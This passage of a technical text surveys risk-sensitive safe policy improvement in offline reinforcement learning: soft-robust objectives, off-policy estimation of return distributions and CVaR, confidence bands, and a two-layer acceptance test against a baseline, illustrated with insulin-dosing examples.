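The percentile criterion ignores how bad the mean return is in environments below the quantile, and it ignores the average across environments. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems by maximizing

(1 − λ) · E[ J(π, M) ] + λ · CVaR[ J(π, M) ],

where the expectation and the CVaR are both over environments. At the level they write as 0.95, the CVaR term averages J over the worst 5% of environments. The weight λ sets how much that term counts.

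The method assumes that one unknown environment stays fixed, whereas earlier soft-robust methods in effect drew a new one at every step. A fixed environment suits medicine better because a patient's state partly indicates how that patient responds to treatment. When λ = 0 and the prior over environments is correct, this assumption also removes the optimizer's bias toward overestimated policies, so the chosen policy's predicted return equals its true return on average.

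The insulin policies in the table illustrate what these methods have in common. The logged data determine the tight-control policy's return distribution, but the 20% chance of slow absorption remains.

| Policy | Mean return (expected / slow absorption) | Percentile criterion, δ = 0.05 | Smallest gain in mean over current practice | Soft-robust, λ = 0.5, worst 5% of environments | 5% CVaR over weeks (expected / slow absorption) |
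|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 68.8 / 68.8 | 68.8 | 0 | 68.8 | 46 / 46 |
| Tight control | 72 / 72 | 72 | 3.2 | 72 | −80 / −80 |
| Steady | 75 / 60 | 60 | −8.8 | 66 | 75 / 60 |

All three objectives rank tight control first, although it has by far the worst severe weeks. Raising λ doesn't help, because it only increases the penalty on the steady policy for its uncertain mean. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that soft-robust methods penalize model error but not the randomness of returns.

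### What the CVaR figures in SPIBB experiments measure

Papers on safe policy improvement often report a CVaR next to the mean, but this CVaR does not necessarily measure protection against bad episodes. For the SPIBB grid, Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and computed that policy's expected return, repeating this process 100,000 times. Their 1% CVaR is the average expected return over the worst 1,000 runs, so it is a CVaR over datasets rather than over episodes.

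The baseline doesn't depend on the dataset, so its expected return is 0.4 in every run and its 1% CVaR by this measure is also 0.4. Its return still varies a good deal from episode to episode, because a quarter of all moves go in an unintended direction.

A 1% CVaR above 0.4 is good evidence about unlucky logs, but it constrains individual episodes only loosely. The only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner, discounted by 0.95 per step. The trip takes at least eight moves, so no return can exceed about 0.70. A policy could therefore average 0.4 even if 43% of its episodes earned almost nothing.

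In Laroche and colleagues' helicopter task, the 10% CVaR averages the worst 30 of 300 training runs, 15 on each of 20 datasets. The baseline's CVaR is below its mean here, which they attribute to inexact evaluation, since they estimated each policy's mean from 10,000 simulated steps. Ordinary deep Q-learning had the worst possible 10% CVaR. In that extreme case, the CVaR over runs also describes individual episodes, because a policy's mean return can be at the minimum only if practically every episode's return is. SPIBB's 10% CVaR exceeded the baseline's for thresholds of 8 and above, which shows that training had become reliable but not how often a typical trained policy crashed.

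In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) follow the same protocol with 10,000 runs and state that by safety they mean protection from parameter uncertainty, not from inherent randomness. One of their tasks rewards a boat for staying close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline's expected return is 29.5. For the methods with safety bounds, the 1% CVaR ranged from 29.6 on logs of 5,000 steps to 38.0 for the best method on logs of a million steps. A policy could achieve such a gain while going over the waterfall more often, if the extra reward near the edge outweighed the loss from the falls.

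*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents Decision Points RL, which changes the behavior policy only where some action has enough observations and looks at least as good as existing behavior, and defers to the behavior policy everywhere else. The paper calls the 5% CVaR "a metric used to measure safe improvement" but gives no formula for it. The grid experiment used 500 random datasets to assess reliability, so the figure is most likely the average over the worst 25 of them. The theorem also bounds only the mean. Its bound is tighter than SPIBB's because it depends on the number of well-observed state-action pairs instead of the size of the whole environment.

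On the grid, Decision Points RL had a better CVaR than its competitors with a similar mean, and SPIBB's CVaR fell when SPIBB had to estimate the behavior policy. Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. It was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions, and it deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time. Rare deviations are easier for a physician to check, which is a safety advantage. But the estimated value is again an average over patients, so the sickest could still do worse than under the clinicians' decisions.

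### The two-layer guarantee

Measuring the tail over episodes isn't enough either if the learner treats its estimate of that tail as exact. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this in a driving task planned from a fixed dataset, where the short route crosses a hazardous cell that the data covers only k times. An agent that maximizes CVaR under the estimated crash probability takes the short route when k is small. Another agent with the same objective considers a set of plausible probabilities and avoids the cell for every k, at first because the risk is uncertain and then, with enough data, because the risk is known to be high.

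A guarantee that covers both layers has the form

Pr( ρ(F_π) ≥ ρ(F_β) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

F_π and F_β are the return distributions of the new policy and the baseline in the true environment, and ρ is a tail measure over episodes, such as CVaR at level α. The outer probability is over datasets. F_π varies with the dataset because the learner chooses π from the data, while F_β is fixed. Setting ρ to the mean recovers ordinary safe policy improvement.

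δ limits how often the procedure may adopt, because of an unlucky log, a policy whose tail is worse by more than ζ. α determines which episodes count as the tail. Suppose many clinics ran the procedure on separate logs from the same environment, with α = δ = 0.05. At most about one in twenty would adopt a policy whose worst 5% of weeks averaged more than ζ below those under current practice. Severe weeks would still occur at the other clinics. Lowering δ requires stronger evidence for the same claim, whereas lowering α changes the claim to one about rarer and more severe weeks.

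Hau and colleagues apply a risk measure to the returns within each environment and then apply it again across environments. For the entropic risk, −(1/a) · log E[exp(−aX)], this gives the same result as pooling all episodes from all environments and applying the measure once. That makes optimization much easier, but the single parameter a then controls aversion to both randomness in the returns and uncertainty about the environment. CVaR lacks this equivalence, so pooling would change the guarantee.

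Pooling can also hide a difference that matters to patients. Suppose one policy has a 98% chance of being in an environment where it returns 70 every week and a 2% chance of being in one where it returns −100 every week. Another policy returns −100 in 2% of weeks and 70 in the rest, whatever the environment. The pooled 5% CVaR is 2 for both. If the outer probability is taken over environments, the two-layer guarantee with α = δ = 0.05, ζ = 0 and current practice's CVaR of 46 accepts the first policy and rejects the second. The first policy's failure would harm every patient at once, and a clinic that wants to reject that policy needs δ below 2%. Lowering α would make no difference, because the policy has no bad weeks in the other 98% of cases.

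## Estimating the return distribution of a policy that has not been run

A guarantee on the tail requires comparing the return distribution of the candidate policy π with that of the behavior policy β. The log contains returns from β, so we can estimate F_β(x) as the fraction of them that are at most x. Because π has not been run, we have to estimate F_π from episodes in which β chose the actions.

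### Why reweighted returns recover only the mean

The mean-based tests described earlier estimate π's mean return by multiplying each logged return G by its importance weight ρ and averaging the products. (From here on, ρ denotes this weight, not a tail measure.) The products ρG can't be used to estimate π's tail in the same way.

Suppose there is only one decision, between a standard dose that always returns 50 and a higher dose that always returns 80. β gives the standard dose 80% of the time and π gives it 20% of the time, so the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the standard dose and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the higher one. Multiplying each return by its weight gives 12.5 in 80% of logged episodes and 320 in the rest. These products average 74, which is π's true mean, but π never has a return of 12.5 or 320. The worst 5% of the products average 12.5, while the worst 5% of π's episodes return 50. The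 variance of the products is about 15,100, compared with 144 for π's returns.

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, prove that the sample variance of the weighted returns ρG can be biased and need not approach the true variance even with unlimited data. This is because squaring ρG also squares the weight ρ, and only the first power of ρ corrects for the change of policy.

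### Reweighting the count

The probability that a return is at most x is itself an average. It is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when G ≤ x and 0 otherwise. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore apply the weight to this indicator. Write h for a possible episode and P_π(h) for its probability under π. Then

F_π(x) = Σ_h P_π(h) · 1{G(h) ≤ x}

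= Σ_h P_β(h) · [P_π(h) / P_β(h)] · 1{G(h) ≤ x}

= E_β[ρ · 1{G ≤ x}].

The second line multiplies and divides by P_β(h), which is legitimate only if β can produce every episode that π can. Computing the ratio in brackets doesn't require knowing the environment. The probabilities of states and rewards appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, which leaves the product of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over the episode's decisions. Replacing the expectation with an average over the n logged episodes gives the estimator, which the paper calls UnO:

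F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ x}.

In the dosing example, F̂(50) is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on average, the correct probability. The same weights work for every x, so we can estimate the whole CDF from a single log. Chandak and colleagues prove that F̂(x) is unbiased at every x and that its largest error over all x shrinks to zero as the log grows. Neither result needs the Markov assumption, and the episodes may come from several behavior policies.

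The table applies the estimator to five logged episodes, sorted by return. The last two columns show variants that come up below.

| Return | Weight | F̂ | F̂ with normalized weights | 1 − estimated upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

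Each episode raises F̂ by a fifth of its weight. At a return of 20, F̂ is (0.5 + 2.0)/5 = 0.5. At 80 it reaches 1.1, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The weights average 1 over all the logs that β might have produced, but in this log they sum to 5.5 instead of 5. In another log they might sum to less than 5, and F̂ would never reach 1.

### Quantiles and CVaR from the estimated CDF

To estimate a tail measure, UnO plugs F̂ into the measure's definition. The estimated quantile q̂ at level α is the smallest logged return at which F̂ reaches α, and the estimated CVaR is

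q̂ − (1/α) · (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · max(q̂ − Gᵢ, 0).

At α = 0.2, the estimated quantile q̂ from the five episodes is 20. Only the return of −40 is below q̂. It is 60 lower and has a weight of 0.5, so the CVaR is 20 − 5 × (0.5 × 60)/5 = −10. Direct averaging gives the same value, because the worst fifth of the estimated distribution is half −40s and half 20s. The simpler formula in the paper's main text gives 20 on this log because it does not correct for surplus probability at the quantile.

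These estimates can be biased even though F̂ is not, because quantiles and CVaR are not linear functions of the CDF. CVaR is the maximum over targets η of η − S(η)/α, as given earlier. Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate of the shortfall S(η) at each target, but the maximum tends to select targets where the estimated shortfall is too small by chance. The estimated CVaR is therefore too high on average, at least when F̂ reaches α. In a safety test, this bias makes the new policy look safer than it is.

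A quantile estimate can be too high or too low, and the error can be large where the CDF is nearly flat. The estimated median of the five episodes is 20, but it would be 70 if the second weight were 1.7 instead of 2.0.

A worse case arises when the candidate's usual actions are rare in the log. If all five weights were 0.1, F̂ would never rise above 0.1. UnO would then set every quantile above that level to the largest logged return, here 80, and the formula would give a 20% CVaR of 58. In effect, this counts the missing weight as good outcomes. Chandak and colleagues point out that this case cannot occur in the limit of unlimited data, but safety tests often must use short logs.

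### Normalizing, clipping and estimating the upper tail

The usual fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, so that the estimated cumulative distribution always reaches 1. This changes the 20% CVaR in the table from −10 to −7.3. When all weights equal 0.1, the CVaR becomes −40, the worst return in the log, whereas the raw formula gave 58.

Normalizing the weights introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. With a single episode, the weight cancels out, so the expected estimate is the behavior policy's CDF, whatever the candidate is. When the behavior policy is also the baseline, a worse candidate can therefore look about as good as the baseline on a short log.

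Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, study problems with a single decision per episode and cap F̂ at 1 instead. A true CDF never exceeds 1, so the cap never increases the error. But it doesn't change values below 1, so it has no effect on a lower quantile or on CVaR at a small α.

Another option is to estimate the probability of a return above x,

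Û(x) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ > x},

and use 1 − Û(x) as the CDF. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the two versions have different variances. F̂(x) adds up weights only for episodes with returns of at most x, so in the lower tail few weights contribute noise. Û(x) adds up all the others. Suppose the true F(x) is 0.05, the weights are unrelated to the returns and their average square is 4. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.014 for F̂ and 0.054 for 1 − Û.

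F̂ is therefore the better choice for the lower tail of returns, and 1 − Û for the upper tail. The 2022 paper recommends the opposite for risk-averse measures of reward, which contradicts its own variance formulas. Its advice is correct when outcomes are costs, because the bad tail is then the upper one. In the five-episode example, 1 − Û puts no probability on the return of −40, so it gives a 20% CVaR of 20 instead of −10. The paper also proposes a combined estimator that uses whichever of the two has the lower sample variance at each x.

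### How the error depends on the weights

For the clipped estimate, the same paper bounds the largest error over all x, with high probability, by

c₁ √(E[ρ²]/n) + c₂ ρmax/n,

where E[ρ²] is the average squared weight under β, ρmax is the largest possible weight, and c₁ and c₂ depend only on the confidence level. If π equals β, every weight is 1 and the error shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√n. Roughly speaking, n logged episodes are worth n/E[ρ²] episodes from the candidate itself.

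Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Once n is larger than a constant times ρmax²/E[ρ²], every estimator has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times √(E[ρ²]/n). Better use of the weights could still improve the constants, but not the worst-case rate.

The constants matter in practice. For one-step problems, the 2021 paper gives the explicit bound

4ρmax · ln(4/δ)/n + 2√(2E[ρ²] · ln(4/δ)/n).

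With ρmax = 10, E[ρ²] = 4, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, this comes to 0.136. An error of ε in the CDF can change CVaR by up to ε/α times the range of possible returns. At α = 0.05, the bound on the CVaR error is therefore 2.7 times that range, which is useless. The bound is this loose partly because it applies the largest error anywhere in the CDF to the lower tail, where F̂ is usually more accurate. A confidence band that is narrower in the tail can give a tighter bound.

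Long episodes cause a more serious problem because the weights multiply across decisions. Suppose β chooses between two doses with equal probability at every step and π chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The weight of each decision is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is 1.04. E[ρ²] is about 2.2 over 20 decisions and about 2,550 over 200. Ignoring constants, reducing √(E[ρ²]/n) to 0.05 takes about 900 episodes of 20 decisions or about a million episodes of 200, even though π differs only slightly from β.

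Chandak and colleagues note that this exponential growth may be unavoidable when the environment is not Markovian. When it is Markovian, there is more room for improvement than the lower bound suggests, because the proof treats each whole trajectory as a separate action in a one-step problem, where data from one trajectory gives no information about another. In a Markov decision process, different episodes can pass through the same state, and a model of the environment can combine their data.

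### Adding a model of the environment

The 2022 paper builds its model-based estimators on a recursion for the CDF. Let F_s be the CDF of the return still to come from state s under π. Then

F_s(x) = E_β[ w(A|s) · F_S′((x − R)/γ) ],

where A is the action, w(A|s) = π(A|s)/β(A|s) is its weight, R is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If x is 60, γ is 0.9 and the next reward is 15, the total is at most 60 exactly when the remaining return is at most (60 − 15)/0.9 = 50. After the last step the remaining return is zero, so the recursion can start there and work backward.

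The direct method estimates the transition and reward probabilities from the log, then applies the recursion in the estimated model with π choosing the actions. It needs no importance weights, so its variance is low, but its bias is hard to assess, especially in states that π would visit often and β rarely visited.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses the logged episodes to correct it. Let F̄_s be the model's CDF in state s, and F̄_s,a its CDF once action a has been chosen there. For a logged step with action a, reward r and next state s′, the estimate is

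F̂_s(x) = F̄_s(x) + w(a|s) · [ F̂_s′((x − r)/γ) − F̄_s,a(x) ].

The algorithm computes this backward through each episode and averages the results at the starting states. The two model terms cancel on average over β's actions, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the model is. If the model is good, the term in brackets is usually smaller than the term it replaces.

Suppose an episode has one step left. The model's estimated probability of a return of at most x is 0.04 under π and 0.10 after the dose the patient actually received, which has weight 1.5. If the return is higher than x, the estimate is 0.04 + 1.5 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.11. If it is at most x, the estimate is 0.04 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.39. Such values can make the averaged curve negative or make it fall as x rises. Huang and colleagues correct this by taking the running maximum and clipping it to the interval from 0 to 1.

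The two possible values in the example differ by 1.5, the same as without a model, where the values are 0 and 1.5. The model reduces the noise from β's choice of actions, but not the noise from what happens afterward. With a perfect model, the doubly robust estimator has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator, at least in problems where each state can occur at only one time step. That minimum still includes the squared weights of all earlier steps, so it can grow quickly with the horizon if transitions are random.

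The proven error bound does not reflect the benefit of the model. It is proportional to the largest single-step weight raised to the power of the horizon, divided by √n. Because it allows for an arbitrarily bad model, it is looser than the bound for weighting alone. Whether a tighter bound exists is an open question.

### Tests on Cliffwalk and a glucose simulator

Huang and colleagues compared these estimators on Cliffwalk, a slippery version of the cliff-walking task mentioned earlier, and on Simglucose, a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Episodes lasted 200 steps in both. The doubly robust estimators, with and without normalized weights, had lower errors than every estimator based on weighting alone, for both the CDF and the risk measures computed from it. With very few episodes, the direct method sometimes had even lower errors.

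Outcomes in Cliffwalk are costs, so the bad ones are in the upper tail. The upper-tail version was far more accurate than F̂ for the mean and CVaR, while F̂ was more accurate for the average over the best outcomes. The combined estimator was never worse than either. The direct method estimated the low-cost end of the distribution well but the high-cost end poorly. A safety test depends on the high-cost end, and a check on typical episodes could easily miss this error.

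The 2021 paper found a similar pattern in one-step problems made from classification datasets. On a dataset with a fairly accurate reward model, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone. On another, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than weighting on small samples but overtook it as the sample grew and the model improved. The direct method's CDF error on that dataset looked competitive, but its estimates of CVaR and other risk measures were much less accurate.

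Chandak and colleagues also tested UnO in a glucose simulator, with a policy that tunes two parameters of a standard insulin-dosing formula. UnO closely recovered the CDF, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR from about 95,000 episodes.

All these experiments favored importance weighting in one respect: the behavior policy β was a mixture of the candidate π and a random policy, so β always had some chance of taking any action π might take. In the UnO glucose experiment the mixture was half and half, so no single decision could have a weight above 2. A clinic's logs come from existing practice, which was not designed to overlap with a policy learned later, so they may be much harder to use.

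### Unknown action probabilities

Importance weights require the probability that β assigned to each logged action. Software that doses patients automatically can record this probability, and UnO then remains valid even if the software used information that the candidate won't have. Clinicians don't record the probabilities of their choices, so an analyst has to estimate them from the log.

If the log contains everything the clinicians responded to, the estimated CDF still converges to the true one. But it is no longer unbiased, so confidence bounds that rely on unbiasedness are no longer guaranteed to hold. If the clinicians also acted on something unrecorded, such as how unwell a patient looked, the estimate can remain wrong however long the log is. A doubly robust estimator gives some protection when β is unknown, because it converges to the truth if either the model or the estimate of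 β does.

### Actions that the behavior policy never takes

The other main requirement is overlap, which means that β gives a positive probability to every action that π might take. Suppose a candidate would give 8% of patients a dose that β never gives to patients like them. The log contains no outcomes for that dose in such patients, so F̂ levels off at about 0.92. The missing 8% does not appear in the lower tail, so the candidate could look safe even if the dose harmed all of these patients.

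Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, fill this gap by assuming the lowest possible return. A patient whose proposed treatment has overlap contributes the usual weighted indicator to F̂(x), while a patient without overlap contributes 1 at every x. In the example, this puts 8% of the estimated distribution at the minimum, so every CVaR at a level of 8% or below equals that minimum. Such a candidate cannot pass a 5% CVaR test unless the baseline's worst 5% of returns are equally bad or the test allows a large margin.

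The error bound has a separate term for these patients. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the clipped CDF is at most

(σ + 1) · √(8 ln(8/δ)/n) + r,

where r is the share of logged patients without overlap. To find σ², take 1/β² for each patient with overlap, where β is the probability of the candidate's treatment, add these up and divide by n. If that probability is 0.5 for the other 92% of patients and δ is 0.05, the first term is about 0.59 with 1,000 patients and 0.059 with 100,000. The share r stays at 0.08, because more records of the same kind say nothing about a treatment that nobody received. A test that only needs an upper limit on the candidate's CDF can leave r out, since filling in 1s can only push the estimate up.

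Any constant between 0 and 1 would give a similar two-sided bound, but filling in 0 would favor policies that rely on untried treatments. A doubly robust version instead uses a model's predictions for patients who would receive those treatments. This can reduce the error considerably if the model is accurate, but the log has no outcomes for those treatments to check it against.

Wan and colleagues use the completed CDF to choose among policies, including policies without full overlap, which an earlier mean-based method penalized infinitely. Their results cover a single decision per patient, deterministic candidate policies and known action probabilities. They leave sequences of decisions to future work.

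For sequences, the upper-tail estimate already has a similar effect. Û(x) omits episodes that β cannot produce, so on average 1 − Û(x) counts them as having low returns, whereas F̂(x) leaves them out of the lower tail. The choice between the two therefore depends on bias as well as variance. F̂ is less noisy in the lower tail, but without overlap it makes the candidate look safer than it is, while 1 − Û is conservative.

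## From estimates to an acceptance test

The estimated CDF of a candidate can make the candidate look better than it is, so an acceptance test needs a limit on how bad the true distribution could be. A confidence band provides this limit with a lower and an upper curve that contain the whole true CDF between them with probability at least 1 − δ over the data.

### A band from intervals at a few returns

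For a fixed return κ, the weighted indicator ρ · 1{G ≤ κ} has mean F_π(κ), so a confidence interval for that mean is a confidence interval for F_π(κ). Chandak and colleagues compute such intervals at K returns, which they call key points, with error rates δ₁ to δ_K that sum to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that any interval fails to contain the true value of F_π at its key point is at most δ.

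A CDF never decreases, so the limits at the key points also determine the band between them. If F_π is at most 0.15 at a return of 9.9, it is at most 0.15 at every lower return too. The upper curve at x is therefore the smallest upper limit among the key points at or above x, and it is 1 beyond the last key point. The lower curve is the largest lower limit among the key points at or below x, and it is 0 before the first.

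The position of the key points matters greatly. Take policy D from the earlier table, which returns 4 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and let possible returns run from 0 to 10. Suppose every interval reaches 0.05 above the true CDF. With key points at 3.9 and 9.9, the lowest mean consistent with the band is 8.8, not far below the true mean of 9.4. With key points at 2 and 8, the lowest mean is 7.0, because the upper curve jumps to 1 just above 8.

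Adding key points narrows these gaps but leaves a smaller error rate for each interval, which makes the intervals wider. Chandak and colleagues set K to log n, use 5% of the logged data to choose the positions and error rates that minimize the area of the band, and compute the band on the other 95%. Any choice made on separate data gives a valid band, so the search doesn't have to find the optimum. A user who cares only about CVaR can instead choose key points that maximize its lower bound, which makes the band tight at low returns and loose elsewhere. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* that a band of this kind is not guaranteed to shrink to the true CDF as the logged data grows.

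### One curve for the mean, the quantiles and CVaR

Every CDF in the band lies at or below the upper curve, so every distribution in the band first-order dominates the distribution whose CDF is the upper curve. That distribution therefore has the lowest values the band allows for the mean, every quantile, CVaR at every level, and any other weighted average of quantiles with non-negative weights.

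For D and a band of half-width 0.05 at every return, the upper curve is 0.05 for returns below 4, 0.15 from 4 up to 10, and 1 from 10 onward. This is the CDF of a policy whose return is 0 with probability 0.05, 4 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.85. Its mean is 8.9. In the worst 10% of its episodes, half return 0 and half return 4, so its 10% CVaR is 2.0. By the same reasoning, the lower curve gives the highest mean, quantiles and CVaR in the band.

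All these bounds hold whenever the band contains the true CDF, so they hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and a clinic can choose the level α after looking at the results. Variance is not consistent with dominance, so bounding it requires a different extreme curve, which follows the upper curve at low returns and then stays flat until it meets the lower curve.

The upper curve puts probability 0.05 on the lowest possible return, even if no logged episode came near it. D's 10% quantile bound is 4 however low that return is, but the bound on its 10% CVaR would fall from 2 to −48 if the lowest possible return were −100 instead of 0. A clinic that assigns a very large penalty to catastrophes will therefore find it very hard to certify anything about a policy's CVaR.

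### How tight the bounds are in practice

Chandak and colleagues tested these bounds on a simulated recommender system, a partially observable gridworld, and the glucose simulator. For the mean, the band was competitive with a bound designed for the mean alone. For the variance, it needed up to ten times less data than a specialized bound, which contains a squared importance-weighted term. The bounds on CVaR and variance took more episodes to tighten than the bound on the median.

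Part of the reason is that, at low returns, clipping the band to values between 0 and 1 tightens the lower curve but not the upper curve, and the upper curve limits the candidate's CVaR.

Bootstrap bounds were much tighter. The bootstrap draws many artificial logs from the real one by sampling episodes with replacement, computes the tail measure on each, and sets the bounds from the spread of the results. These bounds are approximate and may fail with probability greater than δ. They also hold for only one measure at a time, so Chandak and colleagues divided the error rate by four to cover four measures. If the real log contains no severe episodes, neither do the resampled logs, so in a safety test the bounds can look reassuring only because those episodes are missing.

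Both kinds of bound assume that future patients resemble those in the log. If the future CDF may differ from the logged one by up to ε at any return, widening the band by ε on each side keeps it valid. The size of ε has to come from outside the data. In a recommender simulation where users' interests drifted quickly, a band that ignored the drift failed to contain the future CDF.

### The behavior policy's own returns

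The comparison also needs a bound on the baseline. Its returns are in the log and need no weights, so a much simpler band is available. For n independent returns from one distribution, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that

Pr( max over x of |F̂_β(x) − F_β(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to δ gives a band of half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) around the empirical CDF, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a test uses only the lower curve, we can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) for any δ up to one half. At an error rate of 0.025, this one-sided bound requires 738 episodes for a half-width of 0.05 and 18,445 for 0.01. Episodes in clinical records may not be independent, since ten weeks from one patient provide less information than one week from each of ten patients.

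The DKW inequality does not apply directly to the candidate policy. Chandak and colleagues note that the steps of a weighted CDF have unequal heights that may not sum to 1, and that the log may come from several behavior policies. The error bounds of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, are similar to DKW and apply to weighted data, but they require a known upper bound on the importance weights.

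### The test

Thomas and colleagues separated search from testing for the mean. With a band for each policy, the same split extends to any measure M consistent with first-order dominance, such as the mean, a quantile or CVaR. Below, M(U) is the value of M for the distribution with CDF U.

```
Input: log of episodes from β, measure M, margin ζ, error rate δ,
       lowest and highest possible return

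1. Split the log at random into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, choose one candidate π and the key points.
3. On the test part, compute an upper curve U for the candidate with
       Pr( F_π(x) ≤ U(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ/2.
4. On the test part, compute a lower curve L for the baseline with
       Pr( F_β(x) ≥ L(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ/2.
5. If M(U) ≥ M(L) − ζ, return π.
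   Otherwise return β (abstain).
```

When both curves hold and the test accepts, M(F_π) ≥ M(U) ≥ M(L) − ζ ≥ M(F_β) − ζ. The probability that at least one curve fails is at most δ, so the probability of accepting a candidate worse than the baseline by more than ζ is also at most δ. This is the two-layer guarantee, and it compares the candidate with the baseline's true value rather than an estimate. Step 4 may use the whole log because the search for a candidate cannot change the behavior policy's return distribution. Step 3 cannot use the whole log, and like the estimate F̂, it requires overlap and known action probabilities.

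Step 5 can also combine several requirements without further correction to δ. For example, it can require that the mean and the 10%, 5% and 1% CVaRs each be no worse than the behavior policy's.

### A worked example

Suppose the candidate is D and the baseline returns 4 with probability 0.1 and 8 otherwise. Suppose also that both estimated CDFs equal the true ones and both bands have half-width 0.05. D's upper curve gives the bounds already computed, 8.9 for the mean and 2.0 for the 10% CVaR. The baseline's lower curve is the CDF of a policy that returns 4 with probability 0.05, 8 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 7.9. In the worst tenth of its episodes, half return 4 and half return 8, so its 10% CVaR is 6.0.

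The mean test accepts D because 8.9 exceeds 7.9. The CVaR test rejects it because 2.0 is below 6.0, even though D has first-order stochastic dominance over the baseline. The table also includes a narrower band and candidate C, which returns 6 with probability 0.2 and 9 otherwise.

| Candidate | Half-width | Mean: candidate's lower bound / baseline's upper bound | 10% CVaR: candidate's lower bound / baseline's upper bound | Smallest margin that passes the CVaR test |
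|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | 8.90 / 7.90 | 2.0 / 6.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.01 | 9.30 / 7.66 | 3.6 / 4.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 7.95 / 7.90 | 3.0 / 6.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 8.31 / 7.66 | 5.4 / 4.4 | 0 |

For half-widths up to 0.05, D needs a margin of 80 times the half-width. A longer log reduces this margin but never removes it, because D and the behavior policy have the same true 10% CVaR of 4, and with any uncertainty D's could be lower. C has a true CVaR of 6 and passes with no margin once the half-width is 0.02 or less. So at ζ = 0 the test can only certify candidates that improve the tail, and a candidate like D, which improves everything except the tail, needs a positive margin.

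D does worse on the quantile test. At the 10% level, D's lower bound is 4 and the baseline's upper bound is 8 for either half-width, so D fails. The baseline's bound is 8 because its CDF is exactly 0.1 between 4 and 8, and lowering the CDF by any amount moves the quantile to 8. At the 8% level with half-width 0.01, both bounds are 4 and D passes with no margin.

Some of this strictness comes from bounding the two policies separately. Even the baseline would fail at ζ = 0 if it were proposed as a replacement for itself. Petrik and colleagues raised this objection to the usual test on means. Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid the problem for means by bounding the difference between two policies directly. The same idea extends to the CDF because F_π(x) − F_β(x) is the mean of (ρ − 1) · 1{G ≤ x}. That product is zero in every episode if the policies are identical and varies little if they are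 close. CVaR is not linear in the CDF, so it would need an extra step, such as comparing the shortfalls S(η) at every target.

### Why exact dominance cannot be certified

The two bands certify first-order dominance only if D's upper curve lies at or below the baseline's lower curve at every return. Below 4, the baseline's lower curve is 0, while D's upper curve equals the half-width of its band, which is above zero for any finite log. Even if n episodes run under D itself all returned at least 4, a 95% upper limit on the probability of a return below 4 would still be about 3/n.

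A better band wouldn't help. Any candidate that dominates the baseline stops dominating if we move a probability ε of its outcomes to a return below anything the baseline produces. Yet over n episodes, the altered candidate looks no different unless a moved outcome turns up, which has probability at most nε. A test that wrongly certifies the altered candidate at most 5% of the time can therefore certify the original with probability at most 5% + nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability is at most 5%. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1988 proof by Berger that no valid 5% test does better than ignoring the data and declaring dominance at random 5% of the time.

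The argument holds only if there are returns that the baseline produces with zero or vanishing probability. If only a few returns are possible and the baseline sometimes gets the worst one, a candidate that gets it clearly less often can pass the test at that return.

A margin is the usual way out, but its units matter. With half-width 0.01, the bands for D and the baseline certify each of the following:

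- D's CDF is nowhere more than 0.02 above the baseline's.
- D's expected shortfall S(η) is nowhere more than 0.12 above the baseline's.
- D's CVaR is at most about 1.1 below the baseline's at every level from 5% up.

The first two margins shrink in proportion to the half-width. The third does too if the minimum level is fixed. But if the guarantee must cover every α down to zero, the third margin is 4 however narrow the bands are, because at levels below the half-width, D's lower bound is 0, the lowest possible return, while the baseline's upper bound is 4. The earlier guarantee on CVaR at every level, with a single ζ, is therefore practical only if the smallest α is well above the half-width.

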